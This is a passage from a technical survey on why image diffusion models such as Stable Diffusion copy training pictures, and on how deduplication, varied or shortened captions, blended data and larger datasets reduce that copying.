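Very different models copy many of the same pictures, so something about the pictures themselves clearly affects copying. Nasr and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 diffusion models with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. A GAN trains a generator, which makes pictures, against a discriminator, which tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator never receives a training picture as input and learns only from the discriminator's output, whereas a diffusion model trains by reconstructing the training pictures themselves.

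The diffusion models copied 1,280 different pictures and the GAN copied 361. If each had copied pictures at random, about 10 would be on both lists, but 244 were, or two thirds of the GAN's total. Nasr and colleagues concluded that some pictures are inherently less private than others, and left the reason as an open question.

Isolation and simplicity are possible reasons, but so is repetition. The natural near-duplicates that López Amado and colleagues noticed in CIFAR-10 would also affect a GAN trained on the same dataset. The overlap is strong evidence that the copied images aren't random, but it isn't specific evidence that models are more likely to copy outliers.

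### Do rare or oddly specific prompts trigger copies?

A caption tied to one picture makes that picture easier to retrieve, but the caption doesn't have to be unusual. Stable Diffusion reproduced the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz when prompted with only her name. Some of the copies that Somepalli and colleagues found using real user prompts came from prompts that described the picture precisely, such as one naming the actor Jake Gyllenhaal.

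Many of the prompts known to trigger copying are long product descriptions, so they seem rare even though their wording may be common in the training data. *MemBench* (2024) found that specific prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce shirts that are currently on sale and the complete layout of a carpet advertisement. A shopper is unlikely to type such a prompt by accident, but the layouts probably recur across many product pages. *MemBench* suggests this repetition as the reason Stable Diffusion 2 still copies after its developers removed duplicates.

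The way researchers found these prompts also limits what we can learn from them about rarity. Webster searched the captions of heavily duplicated pictures, as did Nasr and colleagues, and such searches will find few truly rare captions. The 10,000 outliers tested on Stable Diffusion probably included many rare captions, and none of the outliers produced a copy, but nobody chose those captions for their rarity or compared them with common ones.

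In their Van Gogh case studies, Naseh and colleagues found that frequent word combinations increased copying. Rarity increases copying only when it means that the words rarely describe other pictures.

A picture's own caption may also not be its best trigger. To look for others, Ma and colleagues start from a target picture and adjust two things together: the random noise at the start of generation and the tokens of the prompt. They continue until every image generated from that range of noise and prompts matches the target. If the noise has means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², the picture's score is

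½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − log σᵢ² − 1)

which is zero for the ordinary noise that a user would start with. A low score means that almost any seed will do, so the model has memorized the picture strongly. A high score means that only carefully chosen noise will produce it.

Ma and colleagues tested this on 76 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 was known to copy and 50 random ones. With the original captions, the scores separated the two groups perfectly. When the prompts came from the method itself, it identified 84% of the copied pictures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They suggest that some pictures that seem safe when prompted with their own captions may be memorized, and that other prompts can cause the model to reproduce them.

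Unusual images and out-of-distribution prompts may make copying more likely, but the evidence is weak. With only 50 random pictures, a 1% limit on false alarms allows none, so a single random picture with a low score could account for the whole drop from 100% to 84%. The search also needs the target picture from the start, so it can show that a triggering prompt exists but not that anyone is likely to type it.

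### Prompts unlike the training captions

No controlled experiment seems to have compared copying rates for prompts inside and outside the training distribution. Such an experiment would grade prompts by their distance from the nearest training caption, generate the same number of images from each, and search the whole training set for matches. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it counts against the idea that models resort to copying training images when prompts fall outside the training distribution.

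Theory does not predict whether copying is more likely when a prompt matches no training caption. For a given caption, the perfect denoiser averages the training pictures that have that caption. If no picture has it, there is nothing to average, and the output depends on how the network extends what it learned from other captions. The proof by Kim and colleagues does not cover this case either, because it concerns a picture and the prompt paired with it in training.

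The best-known example offered as evidence that unusual prompts make copying more likely is a request for a flower made of fire, which returned a picture of orchids. The prompt is unusual, but it and the picture's caption are both about flowers, so that association alone may explain the result. Somepalli and colleagues present it as an example and didn't measure whether unusual prompts led to more copies than ordinary ones.

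Captions from the training set can also produce exact copies of pictures they were not paired with. Webster found 37 such cases in version 1 of Stable Diffusion, in addition to the template copies. One flooring caption led Midjourney to reproduce one product photograph and Stable Diffusion 2 to reproduce another. A mismatch between prompt and picture is therefore not evidence that the prompt was outside the training distribution.

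If unfamiliar prompts caused copying, real users should see more of it than researchers who prompt with training captions. Somepalli and colleagues' measurements from 2022 and 2023 show a lower rate for user prompts than for training captions, but this is weak evidence because the model version and the search for copies also changed.

Changing a memorized prompt gives a better comparison, because the model stays the same. Majhi and Bagchi added random tokens to prompts, making them less like any training caption, and copying fell sharply. In Naseh and colleagues' experiments, the nonsense sentence about a rubber wader gave fewer close matches than "Van Gogh starry night". The nonsense sentence also left out the artist's name, so its strangeness may not explain the difference. Still, 36% of its outputs were close matches, a high rate for a sentence that presumably appears in no caption. A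 strange prompt can therefore lead to a copy if it contains the right words.

These experiments began with prompts that already caused copying, so any change was likely to reduce it. They can't show what happens when an unfamiliar prompt has no connection to a memorized picture. Studies of detection methods usually assume that such prompts don't cause copying. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) took its 500 non-memorized prompts from the COCO caption dataset, the prompt collection Lexica, a dataset about the game Tuxemon, and text written by GPT-4. The assumption is reasonable, but to confirm it, researchers would have to search the training set for matches to each output.

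### New combinations of familiar things

Many prompts are unfamiliar only because they combine known things in a new way, such as a cat eating sushi with chopsticks. In small experiments, models can handle such requests without copying a whole picture. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained a model on 200,000 small pictures of circles. The circles were large or small and red or blue, on a light or dark background, for eight possible combinations. The training set contained only four of these, a base combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The model drew the other four correctly, and these outputs could not be copies because no training picture had those combinations.

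Ge and colleagues argue that models generalise in this way when the right rule is also the simplest one that fits the training data. They trained a much smaller network to return its input unchanged on the four known combinations, and it did the same on the new ones. They could also force networks to fit the known combinations but give wrong answers on the new ones, but those networks needed larger weights. The training data alone didn't determine the answer, so a model could in principle have failed on every new combination.

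Some do fail. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, trained models on computer-generated scenes with one to three objects, then asked for more objects at specified places. The models had the same basic design and the same pictures, but received the locations in different forms:

- With a grid marking every object, the model could place up to seven.
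- With a list of coordinates for every object, it could place only three.
- With a grid marking just one of the objects, it could place only two.

Training on scenes with up to five objects raised these limits to ten, six and three. When every training scene had only one object, none of the three models could place more than one.

In the successful model, each part of the picture depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby location instructions. Bradley then built this restriction into the model that had managed only two objects, and it could place nine. This is good evidence that local processing helps models compose new scenes, but how far the explanation extends to prompts in ordinary language is less clear. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, Bradley found that pixels depended mostly on nearby pixels, but different pixels did not depend on separate parts of the prompt. Bradley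 did find some evidence of such separation in the network's internal features.

The failures aren't evidence that models fall back on stored pictures either, because Bradley measured whether the objects were in the right places, and a badly composed scene can still be new. Success doesn't rule out all copying, though. A scene with seven objects can't reproduce a whole training picture that has at most three, but it can reuse parts of several. Bradley builds on earlier work that explains the creativity of diffusion models as a mosaic of local patches from different training pictures. Stable Diffusion's repeated sofa is an example of reuse on a larger scale.

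## How are duplicates removed, and how much does it help?

Deduplication means deleting repeated images before training so that the model is less likely to copy them. Identical files are easy to find. Near-duplicates are harder to find, such as the same photograph resized, watermarked, or reused in a shop's advertisement for a different carpet. Copying fell in every published before-and-after test, though few of these tests changed only the duplicates. Template copies survive deduplication much better than exact copies.

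### From identical files to near-duplicates

The method that takes the least computation gives each file a short code, called a hash, that depends on every byte in it. Identical files have identical hashes, so a program can find them by sorting the hashes. Webster reports that about 500 million images in the English-language part of LAION are duplicates of this kind, which is around 70% of all the duplicates found there so far.

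Saving a picture again as a JPEG changes its bytes and therefore its hash. A perceptual hash instead depends on how the picture looks. The usual version, pHash, splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, keeps only the coarsest, and turns them into a string of bits. Two pictures probably match if few of their bits differ. Compression and resizing barely affect the coarse patterns, but cropping or flipping the picture moves them. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) shows that a picture and its mirror image can differ in as many bits as two unrelated pictures, so no cut-off separates mirrored copies from unrelated pictures.

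Developers look for cropped or flipped duplicates by comparing the images' CLIP or SSCD vectors. SSCD is better suited to this in principle because it was designed to detect copies.

Aubin and colleagues used all these methods to build MONET, an open collection of 103.8 million captioned pictures. Matching web addresses and perceptual hashes, which takes less computing than SSCD, removed about 21.6 million pictures, or about 80% of all those removed as duplicates. SSCD then removed another 5.2 million. From each group of matches SSCD found, the team kept the picture with the best resolution and the highest score for visual appeal. Even with SSCD, deduplication took only 2% to 3% of the computing time that went into the collection.

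### Searching two billion pictures

Two billion pictures form about two quintillion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Even storing a CLIP vector of 1,024 numbers for each picture would take about four terabytes. Webster and colleagues deduplicated the English-language part of LAION in several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, by compressing the vectors and searching only part of the collection for each picture:

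1. A small network shortens each CLIP vector to 128 numbers. Its training keeps near neighbours close together.
2. The program sorts the shortened vectors into 65,536 groups, each around a central vector. A search covers only the groups nearest to the picture in question.
3. The program subtracts the group's centre from each vector and cuts the remainder into 4 or 16 pieces. It replaces each piece with the closest of 256 standard ones, so a piece takes up one byte.

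With four pieces per picture, two billion pictures fit into about eight gigabytes.

Compression this strong distorts distances. Let q(y) be the compressed version of picture y. The program measures

d(x, y) = ‖x − q(y)‖

and even d(x, x), the distance from a picture to its own compressed version, is not zero. It also varies between groups, so a fixed cut-off worked badly. But true duplicates have nearly identical vectors, which usually compress to the same code, and this makes d(x, y) equal to d(x, x). Webster and colleagues therefore count y as a duplicate of x if

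|d(x, x) − d(x, y)| / d(x, x) < 0.01

This threshold is adaptive, because the permitted difference depends on how badly the compression distorted x.

The last step is to group the duplicates and keep one picture from each group. Webster and colleagues go through the dataset in order and add each picture's later duplicates to its group. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C look rather different. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, use a stricter rule for Stable Diffusion 3. Once their program has marked B as a duplicate of A, it does not search for further matches to B, so it keeps C unless C matches a picture it has kept.

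Using three versions of the index, Webster and colleagues found 625, 640 and 682 million duplicates in LAION, which they round to 700 million, or about a third of the pictures. Between 91% and 92% of the matches were correct, as judged by a conservative threshold on the uncompressed CLIP vectors rather than by people. At 91%, a developer who deleted all 682 million would lose about 60 million pictures that were not duplicates. The search also misses some real duplicates, because Webster and colleagues wanted to find many quickly rather than find them all.

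### How OpenAI deduplicated the data for DALL-E 2

OpenAI found that early versions of DALL-E 2 sometimes reproduced training pictures. Its researchers generated images from 50,000 training captions, ranked them by similarity to the captions' original pictures, and inspected the closest matches by eye. They found a few hundred copies, a rate below 1%. Almost all were simple vector graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training set. For example, the set might contain the same clock drawn at one, two and three o'clock.

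To avoid comparing every pair among hundreds of millions of pictures, OpenAI first sorted them into clusters by appearance and compared pictures only within each cluster. With 1,024 clusters, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test on part of the data. It missed the pairs that were split by a boundary between clusters. OpenAI then clustered the data five times, using a different random sample to set the boundaries each time, and found 97%.

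If the five attempts had missed pairs independently, they would have missed fewer than one pair in 10,000. They missed 3%, so they must tend to miss the same pairs, presumably because the pictures in those pairs are the least alike. This matters little for heavily repeated pictures. In a group of 100 copies, the first picture would lead to the removal of about 97% of the others, and one of the survivors would probably lead to the removal of most of the rest. About two would remain, well below the eight copies at which pictures began to appear regularly in the CIFAR-10 experiments by López Amado and colleagues.

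Deduplication removed almost a quarter of OpenAI's data. Many of the deleted images differed in meaningful ways, and OpenAI worried that a model needs, for example, several images of the same clock at different times to learn to tell the time. It therefore trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated dataset. Human raters slightly preferred the images from the model trained on deduplicated data.

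OpenAI then repeated the test with 50,000 captions and found no copies. It also searched the entire training set for the closest match to each output, in case the model had copied a picture with a different caption, and again found none. With no copies in 50,000 outputs, the true rate for such captions is probably below 0.006%. However, the test used one output per caption, so it could easily miss a picture that the model copies only once in several hundred tries with the same caption. It also compared whole images, which is a poor way to find a copied object in a new setting, such as a sofa in a different room.

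### Before and after in other models

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: DALL-E 2, 50,000 training captions | A few hundred copies | None |
| Nasr and colleagues: CIFAR-10, about a million outputs | 1,280 pictures copied | 986 |
| Esser and colleagues: small test models, 350,000 captions | Not given as a number | About a fifth as many suspected copies |
| Webster: Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, exact copies | 71 | 4 |
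| Webster: Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, template copies | 45 | 21 |

Deduplication appears to have helped less on CIFAR-10 than it did for OpenAI. Nasr and colleagues used an off-the-shelf tool with a similarity threshold of 0.85 to remove 5,275 of the 50,000 images, and the number of images copied fell by 23%. They expected deduplication to help more on web-scale datasets, where they had seen a much stronger link between repetition and copying.

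That 23% is unreliable, because the two counts may come from quite different models. The 1,280 copies came from sixteen models, each trained on a random half of the dataset, and small datasets make copying more likely. Nasr and colleagues describe the 986 as coming from one model trained on the deduplicated data. They also tested two published diffusion models trained on all 50,000 pictures, duplicates included, and found only 301 and 232 copies in a million outputs. Differences in training can evidently change the count much more than deduplication did here. Still, the result shows that a model can copy hundreds of pictures after its developers remove the near-duplicates they can find.

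Esser and colleagues ran a better-controlled test for Stable Diffusion 3. They compared two models with the design of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one trained on data with only exact duplicates removed and the other on data with near-duplicates (SSCD scores above 0.5) removed as well. They then repeated on both models the search that Nasr and colleagues had run on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies about fivefold when they required ten nearly identical outputs per caption, and it also reduced the number when they required more or fewer.

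They call these images "potentially memorized" because they found them by comparing outputs with each other and did not confirm a match in the training set. The fivefold figure describes test models, not Stable Diffusion 3. But exact duplicates had already been removed from the baseline's training data, so the test measures only the added benefit of removing more than exact duplicates.

Esser and colleagues' comparison is also relevant to the dispute over why Stable Diffusion 2 copies less than version 1. Kim and No mainly credit a change in how the text encoder pads short prompts. Both models in the comparison had the newer padding, so padding can't explain the difference between them. Near-duplicates therefore seem to cause copying even without the old padding, but we can't tell from this how much deduplication contributed to the drop between versions 1 and 2.

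Webster's own comparison, in which both the text encoder and the data changed, has other weaknesses. Webster reports no exact copies in version 2 in the text of the paper but lists four in the results table, so the count is uncertain. Webster also chose the 30,000 most promising captions by testing them on version 1. Captions of pictures that only version 2 had memorized would probably not be among them, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement.

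Still, exact copies fell by 94%, but template copies fell by only 53%. Deduplication that misses templates would explain this gap, although the new padding may also have contributed.

### Why template copies survive

Standard methods compare whole pictures, so a difference in one region, such as the floor of a showroom, can hide a perfect match everywhere else. Suppose two showroom photographs are identical apart from the floor, where pixel values typically differ by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the floor covers a fraction p of the picture, the pixel distance between the photographs is

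0.3 · √p

If the floor covers a third of the picture, the distance between the two pictures is about 0.17. Nasr and colleagues counted pictures as near-duplicates only if the distance between them was within 0.1, so they would miss this pair unless the floor covered less than a ninth of the picture. According to Webster, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a perceptual hash. A large change in colour or pattern can also alter the coarse patterns that such a hash is based on.

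Online shops produce these pictures in huge numbers. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) describes how print-on-demand companies paste customers' designs onto stock photographs of T-shirts, phone cases and shower curtains. Their software adjusts each design to fit the product, and many websites may use the same photograph. Yarkoni and colleagues found that existing lists of duplicates in LAION often omitted these variants.

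They then tested whether ordinary prompts could reproduce the templates. They collected 108 short product phrases from shopping sites and added a simple description to each, such as "Floral" or "Abstract Art". They generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without using training captions or the training set. They identified 67 templates in all, and 43 of the phrases produced at least one. The prompt "Abstract Art Unisex T-Shirt" produced a recognisable person who had modelled the shirt for a shop.

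To identify templates, Yarkoni and colleagues used a program to mask out the product's printed area and looked for images whose remaining parts were nearly identical. They also searched by eye, which makes their count less objective than one based on a fixed threshold. In a survey, 70 volunteers compared outputs with the suspected sources, and their answers supported the researchers' judgements.

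Real users write prompts like these, but it is unclear how often the prompts produce copies. The product phrases appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 818 of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts. Yarkoni and colleagues picked 35 short prompts containing the phrases and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 15 produced template copies. Longer prompts might produce copies less often, so 15 in 35 is not an estimate for all such prompts.

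In a further experiment, they made their own templates by photographing a coffee mug in three places and filling part of each photograph with different patterns. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results, it reproduced the photographs with new patterns. When they used more realistic product pictures, the model no longer reproduced a template exactly but still blended templates and copied objects from them. Backgrounds from the mug pictures also appeared when they asked for a tea cup. This supports the idea that repeating part of a picture is enough to make a model copy that part, even if no whole picture repeats.

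Developers could mask the part that varies before comparing pictures, but they would first have to know where it is. A looser threshold on whole pictures could also work. OpenAI's method removed clocks that differed only in the time, so it probably removed some templates as well. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a recent image model whose developers grouped similar pictures and limited the size of very large groups to suppress repeated stock photographs, banners and product layouts.

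### How similar is too similar?

Raising the similarity threshold preserves more variety but misses more duplicates. Aubin and colleagues merged pictures with SSCD scores above 0.75, which SSCD's developers had found to be 90% precise on a standard test. They checked this threshold by inspecting pairs at score intervals of 0.05. Pairs above it were consistently crops, flips, recoloured versions or watermarked copies. Below it, they found related but different pictures, such as separate frames from one series, and kept them. Esser and colleagues used 0.5 in their test models, which would remove many more pictures. Mage-Flow's developers used a cosine similarity of 0.9, but thresholds for different networks are not directly comparable.

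Webster suggests that removing templates may require semantic deduplication, which looks for pictures with similar content even if they are not altered copies. One such method, SemDeDup, removed about half of 400 million LAION pictures without harming CLIP's ability to recognise objects. However, a model that generates pictures may need more examples than one that only recognises what is in them.

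Semantic deduplication could also make some copying worse. *Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (2026) reports experiments on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion training that Stable Diffusion 3 uses. The researchers repeated target pictures a fixed number of times and varied how many other pictures of the same class the training set contained. With four copies of each target, the share of targets they could extract fell from 100% to 6.7% as the number of different pictures in its class rose from 25 to 400.

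The protection came from the variety of the data, not just the amount. The researchers could extract 80.7% of the targets when they filled the 400 places with 25 pictures repeated 16 times each, but only 18.0% when they used 400 different pictures. After longer training, the figures were 78% and 30%.

This fits the theory that different pictures nearby give a model something to interpolate between. Deleting most of the pictures that merely resemble a photograph may make that photograph easier to copy. No published test seems to have compared this risk with the benefit of removing templates, so it is unclear which effect would be larger at web scale.

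The same experiments support removing near-duplicates in the narrower sense. Copies with altered brightness, contrast or pixel noise led to about as much extraction as exact copies. These changes don't provide the variety that protects a picture from extraction, so removing only identical files would leave much of the problem in place.

Some repetition also reflects what people want from a model. Tourists photograph the Eiffel Tower from thousands of angles. A strict threshold would keep most of those pictures, while semantic deduplication might delete many of them. Famous paintings are more difficult, because good reproductions of *The Starry Night* should look identical. Deduplication would leave only a few of them, along with photographs of the painting in a frame, on a mug or on a wall. The model might then draw the painting less accurately when a user asks for it by name.

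Whether that is a loss depends partly on copyright. Nasr and colleagues write that memorization "might be expected" when a picture makes up a large share of the data, but could still be a problem if the picture is copyrighted. Van Gogh's paintings are in the public domain, while a film poster with as many copies probably isn't, and image-similarity scores don't reflect that difference. Developers could keep a few copies of chosen works, or keep them all and vary their captions. OpenAI's raters preferred the deduplicated model overall, but losing a few famous pictures would hardly affect an overall rating.

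### Models that inherit copies

Deduplication works only if it happens before training. Many popular models are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1, and they start with whatever that model has memorized. Webster tested two of them on the prompts that had triggered copies in the original. The original model had produced 71 exact copies and 45 template copies. OpenJourney, fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, produced 73 and 29, and Realistic Vision, fine-tuned for photographic realism, produced 90 and 32. Developers who clean their fine-tuning data can therefore still release a model that copies images from the original model's training data.

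Realistic Vision may produce extra exact copies because fine-tuning made the model reproduce already memorized photographs more faithfully, so that more of them passed Webster's pixel threshold. The extra copies probably don't come from new memorization, since the pictures are from the original training data.

Synthetic training data could also pass on copies. Other image models, including FLUX.1-schnell, generated about 13.8 million of MONET's pictures. If one of those models reproduces a product template, the template enters the new dataset as an apparently original picture. Aubin and colleagues also ran their SSCD search on the synthetic pictures, which should remove whole copies of other pictures in the collection. The search would be less effective against templates, and it could not match a copy to a source picture that was never in the collection.

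### What is known about newer models?

The newest models with published replication tests date from 2024. Yarkoni and colleagues tested three of them (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-schnell and Midjourney 6.1) with phrases that had triggered replication in Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three produced some images with recognisable elements of the old templates, though less often than earlier models. In Midjourney 6.1, the prompt "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt" still produced images that closely resembled the shop's photograph. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced one beach-towel advertisement, but its output still included a person in the same pose.

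These examples show that some newer models still copy templates, but not how often they do so. Yarkoni and colleagues chose phrases that had already triggered copying in an older model and did not search the newer ones as thoroughly, so a newer model might have memorized other templates that these phrases don't trigger.

Researchers still test their methods mainly on old models. Zhao and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 in a 2026 paper. Kim and No chose version 1.4 because earlier studies provide known memorized prompts for it, and they write that nobody has systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX for memorization. Using the same old models makes remedies easier to compare but leaves the replication rates of the models people now use largely unknown.

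There is more public information about how developers prepared their data. Besides MONET and the 4-billion-parameter model trained on it, at least two image models from 2026 come with a description of deduplication:

- For *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the developers used SSCD and 16,000 clusters, the same number as for Stable Diffusion 3. They kept one picture from each group of near-duplicates and removed about 20% of the candidates.
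- For Mage-Flow, the developers started with about 10 billion captioned pictures and kept 1.3 billion. That reduction includes other filters as well as deduplication. They kept the best picture from each group of duplicates but searched for duplicates within each source dataset, so this step alone would not catch a picture that appears in several of them.

The *HiDream-O1-Image* developers and Aubin and colleagues both say they deduplicated partly to reduce memorization. The published removal rates measure how much repetition these methods found, but a 20% cut could still leave many product templates in the data. To test whether the finished models reproduce training images, someone would have to run prompts like Yarkoni and colleagues' and search the training data for matches. Anyone could do this for the model trained on MONET, because Aubin and colleagues have released the dataset with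 an SSCD search index.

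## Can new captions or added dummy data weaken memorization?

Unlike deduplication, which removes images from the training set, some remedies keep every image and change its caption or add other data. In small fine-tuning experiments, varying the captions substantially reduced copying with little effect on image quality. The case for "dummy data" is weaker. Research on copying doesn't seem to use the term, and filler that looks nothing like a given training image probably does little to keep the model from copying it.

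### Twenty captions for each picture

Somepalli and colleagues tested five ways of changing captions during training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the same 10,000 LAION pictures as in their duplication experiments and again measured dataset similarity. The duplicated version of this set repeats some pictures along with their captions, at a duplication factor of 5.

| Change to captions during training | Similarity, no duplicates | Similarity, pictures and captions duplicated | FID, no duplicates |
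|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 | 18.7 |
| Random choice among 20 BLIP captions and the original | 0.420 | 0.470 | 16.6 |
| Slight Gaussian noise on the encoded caption | 0.560 | 0.598 | 20.6 |
| Random words instead of the caption, 40% of the time | 0.565 | 0.580 | 16.0 |
| An occasional random word added or swapped in | 0.638 | 0.669 | 17.2 |
| An occasional repeated word | 0.614 | 0.644 | 16.7 |

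Multiple captions worked best by a wide margin. Occasional random words didn't help and repeated words helped very little, probably because a caption with one odd word still identifies the same picture. Both also did badly in a third version of the dataset, where the repeated pictures already had varied captions, raising similarity from 0.576 to about 0.64. Somepalli and colleagues don't explain this increase.

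Multiple captions probably worked for the same reason as partial duplication. With 21 captions, the model was trained on each picture-caption pair only about eight times, instead of 160.

Replacing whole captions with random words works similarly, as long as the words change each time. The fixed random labels that Gu and colleagues used increased memorization because each one identified a particular picture.

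Multiple captions had little effect on how well the outputs followed their prompts. The CLIP score, which measures how closely a picture's CLIP vector matches its prompt's, fell from 30.5 to 30.3. Even with 21 captions per picture, duplication still raised similarity from 0.420 to 0.470.

Some copying may have remained at a score of 0.420, because some of the top 5% of outputs could still have passed the usual threshold of 0.5. Comparing ordinary outputs with the training set may also miss pictures that the model could restore from a strong hint. *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie* (2024) describes a more demanding test that adds heavy noise to a training picture and measures how closely the model's reconstruction matches the training data. Somepalli and colleagues did not run such a test on their caption methods.

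The test prompts may also have exaggerated the benefit of multiple captions. Somepalli and colleagues prompted each model with the kind of captions it had trained on. The model trained on multiple captions therefore received mostly BLIP's captions, while the unmodified model received the original web captions. BLIP's captions are usually plainer, and a plain prompt is less likely to single out one picture.

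### One plain caption instead of twenty

Plain captions can reduce copying even when they aren't varied. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models with Generalized Caption*, fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 LAION pictures and asked GPT-3.5 to shorten each caption to fewer than five words. For example, "2-Ton Multi-Directional Roller Head Pipe Welding Stands" became "Pipe welding stands in action". Similarity fell from 0.662 to 0.449, while FID stayed at 17.4. Making the captions more general without shortening them as much gave a similarity of 0.529.

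One very plain caption per picture therefore did almost as well as Somepalli and colleagues' 21 captions. This suggests that some of the benefit of multiple captions came from BLIP's plainer wording. The result also fits the theory of the perfect denoiser, because "pipe welding stands" describes more pictures than a caption that gives the exact model of stand.

Training only on five-word captions probably makes a model harder to control, because it has little opportunity to learn what longer descriptions mean. Li and colleagues reported only similarity and FID, so their results don't show how well the model followed detailed prompts. Using several captions of different lengths might avoid this problem, because the model would still see some detailed ones.

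Neither new captions nor added dummy data helps a model that takes no text. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this point about most earlier recommendations and proposes a training method for models without prompts.

### What could "dummy data" mean?

Programmers use "dummy data" for placeholder records that let them test software without real ones. In work on diffusion models, there is no established method with that name. Someone who suggests adding dummy data to prevent copying could mean any of these:

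- unrelated filler pictures
- more real pictures of the same kind as those that need protection
- pictures and captions from another source, blended into the training examples

Researchers have tested blending and adding more pictures of the same kind, but there seems to be no direct test of unrelated filler.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that unrelated filler would help much. In the earlier example, a picture is at 10, its nearest neighbour is at 0, and the noise has strength σ = 1. If a developer adds 1,000 filler pictures at 0, their combined weight for an input of 10 is 1,000 · exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times that of the picture at 10, so the denoiser still returns 10. One new picture at 10.5 would get 47% of the total weight and move the output to 10.2.

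Dummy data is even less relevant when it has its own captions, because it then doesn't enter the average for the protected picture's caption.

López Amado and colleagues came close to testing whether dummy data weakens memorization when they added a few handwritten digits to a training set of CIFAR-10 photographs. The photographs were in effect dummy data for the digits, yet the model could still memorize a digit that appeared only once.

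A fair test of filler would keep the number of times the model sees each original picture constant. Otherwise, filler might seem to work only because it lowers that number. If a developer adds 10,000 filler pictures to a dataset of 10,000 and trains for the same number of steps, the model sees each original half as often, so it will probably copy less. Halving the training time without adding filler would reduce exposure by the same amount.

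Dummy data could have some effect even then, because it takes up some of the network's capacity and reduces each original image's share of the training loss. The size of this effect is unknown. The dummy data could also make the model worse at its intended task.

### Blending in pictures from another source

The closest tested method to dummy data is dual fusion, which Li and colleagues combined with their short captions. For each training picture x with caption y, the program draws a random picture x′ with caption y′ from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 200 categories with 500 small pictures each. It then blends the pictures and the captions separately:

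z = (1 − w) · E(x) + w · E(x′)

c = (1 − v) · T(y) + v · T(y′)

Here E converts a picture to Stable Diffusion's compressed representation, and T is the text encoder. The model learns to remove noise from the blended picture z, given the blended caption c, so it never trains on exactly the original picture and rarely sees the same blend twice.

The best settings were w = 0.1 and v = 0.5, so the second source supplied a tenth of the picture and half of the caption. The similarity score fell from 0.662 to 0.374, and FID improved slightly, from 17.4 to 16.0. The reported reduction of 43.5% is in the similarity score, not the number of copies. The share of outputs scoring above 0.5 must have fallen from more than 5% to less than 5%, but the published figures don't show by how much.

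| Method | Similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original captions, no blending | 0.662 | 17.4 |
| Short captions only | 0.449 | 17.4 |
| Blending only | 0.416 | 16.9 |
| Short captions and blending | 0.374 | 16.0 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the captions. With the picture weight held at 0.1, raising the caption weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered similarity from 0.417 to 0.374. Li and colleagues also tried blending the pictures at the same weight but appending the second caption to the first. Similarity was then 0.454, no better than with short captions alone.

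This makes sense because a blend with w = 0.1 is still nine tenths the original picture. The average of these blends over all possible partners is a slightly faded copy of the original, which the model can still store. Larger picture weights remove more of the original but make the outputs much worse. When both weights were 0.5, similarity fell to 0.257 but FID rose to 62.

Dual fusion may not be better than using multiple captions. Li and colleagues compared their 0.374 with the 0.420 that Somepalli and colleagues had published, but the two studies started from different baselines. In a later comparison, some of the same researchers reported 0.412 for dual fusion, with an FID of 17.5. That is close to the result for blending without short captions, so the later test may have left out the short captions. In any case, the gap between dual fusion and multiple captions is too small to rank them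 with confidence.

Similarity also can't fall to zero, because two unrelated photographs of the same subject have something in common. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoyalDiffusion*, estimated a realistic minimum by using Bing to find real pictures that matched the test prompts. Their best models came close to that minimum by combining short captions and dual fusion with a change to the network, so that it processes some of the detail that early layers normally pass straight to later ones. They reported a 49% reduction in similarity with comparable image quality. When a model is already near the minimum, a further drop in the score may have little to do with copying.

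### Adding more pictures of the same kind

More data generally reduces copying. Somepalli and colleagues trained on increasingly large subsets of 100,000 LAION pictures, and both similarity and FID generally fell as the subsets grew. But they kept the number of training steps fixed, so their result doesn't separate the benefit of adding new pictures from the benefit of repeating the old ones less often.

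Bonnaire and colleagues did separate these effects and found that new pictures delay copying in their own right. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* gives developers a way to use this delay. On CIFAR-10, the training and validation losses began to diverge after a time roughly proportional to the number of pictures. A developer could therefore measure this time on a few small subsets, extrapolate to the full dataset, and stop training before the model starts to memorize.

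Marion and Wu found that enlarging either the dataset or the model improves the outputs, but a larger model also begins to memorize sooner. A developer who adds data and then uses a larger model to take advantage of it may lose some of the protection against memorization that the added data provides.

The flow-matching experiments suggest that the new pictures also have to differ from each other and resemble the ones at risk. This is hard to arrange for the most isolated pictures. A hospital with one scan of a rare condition can't easily find hundreds of similar ones, and adding thousands of ordinary scans may leave the rare scan almost as isolated as before.

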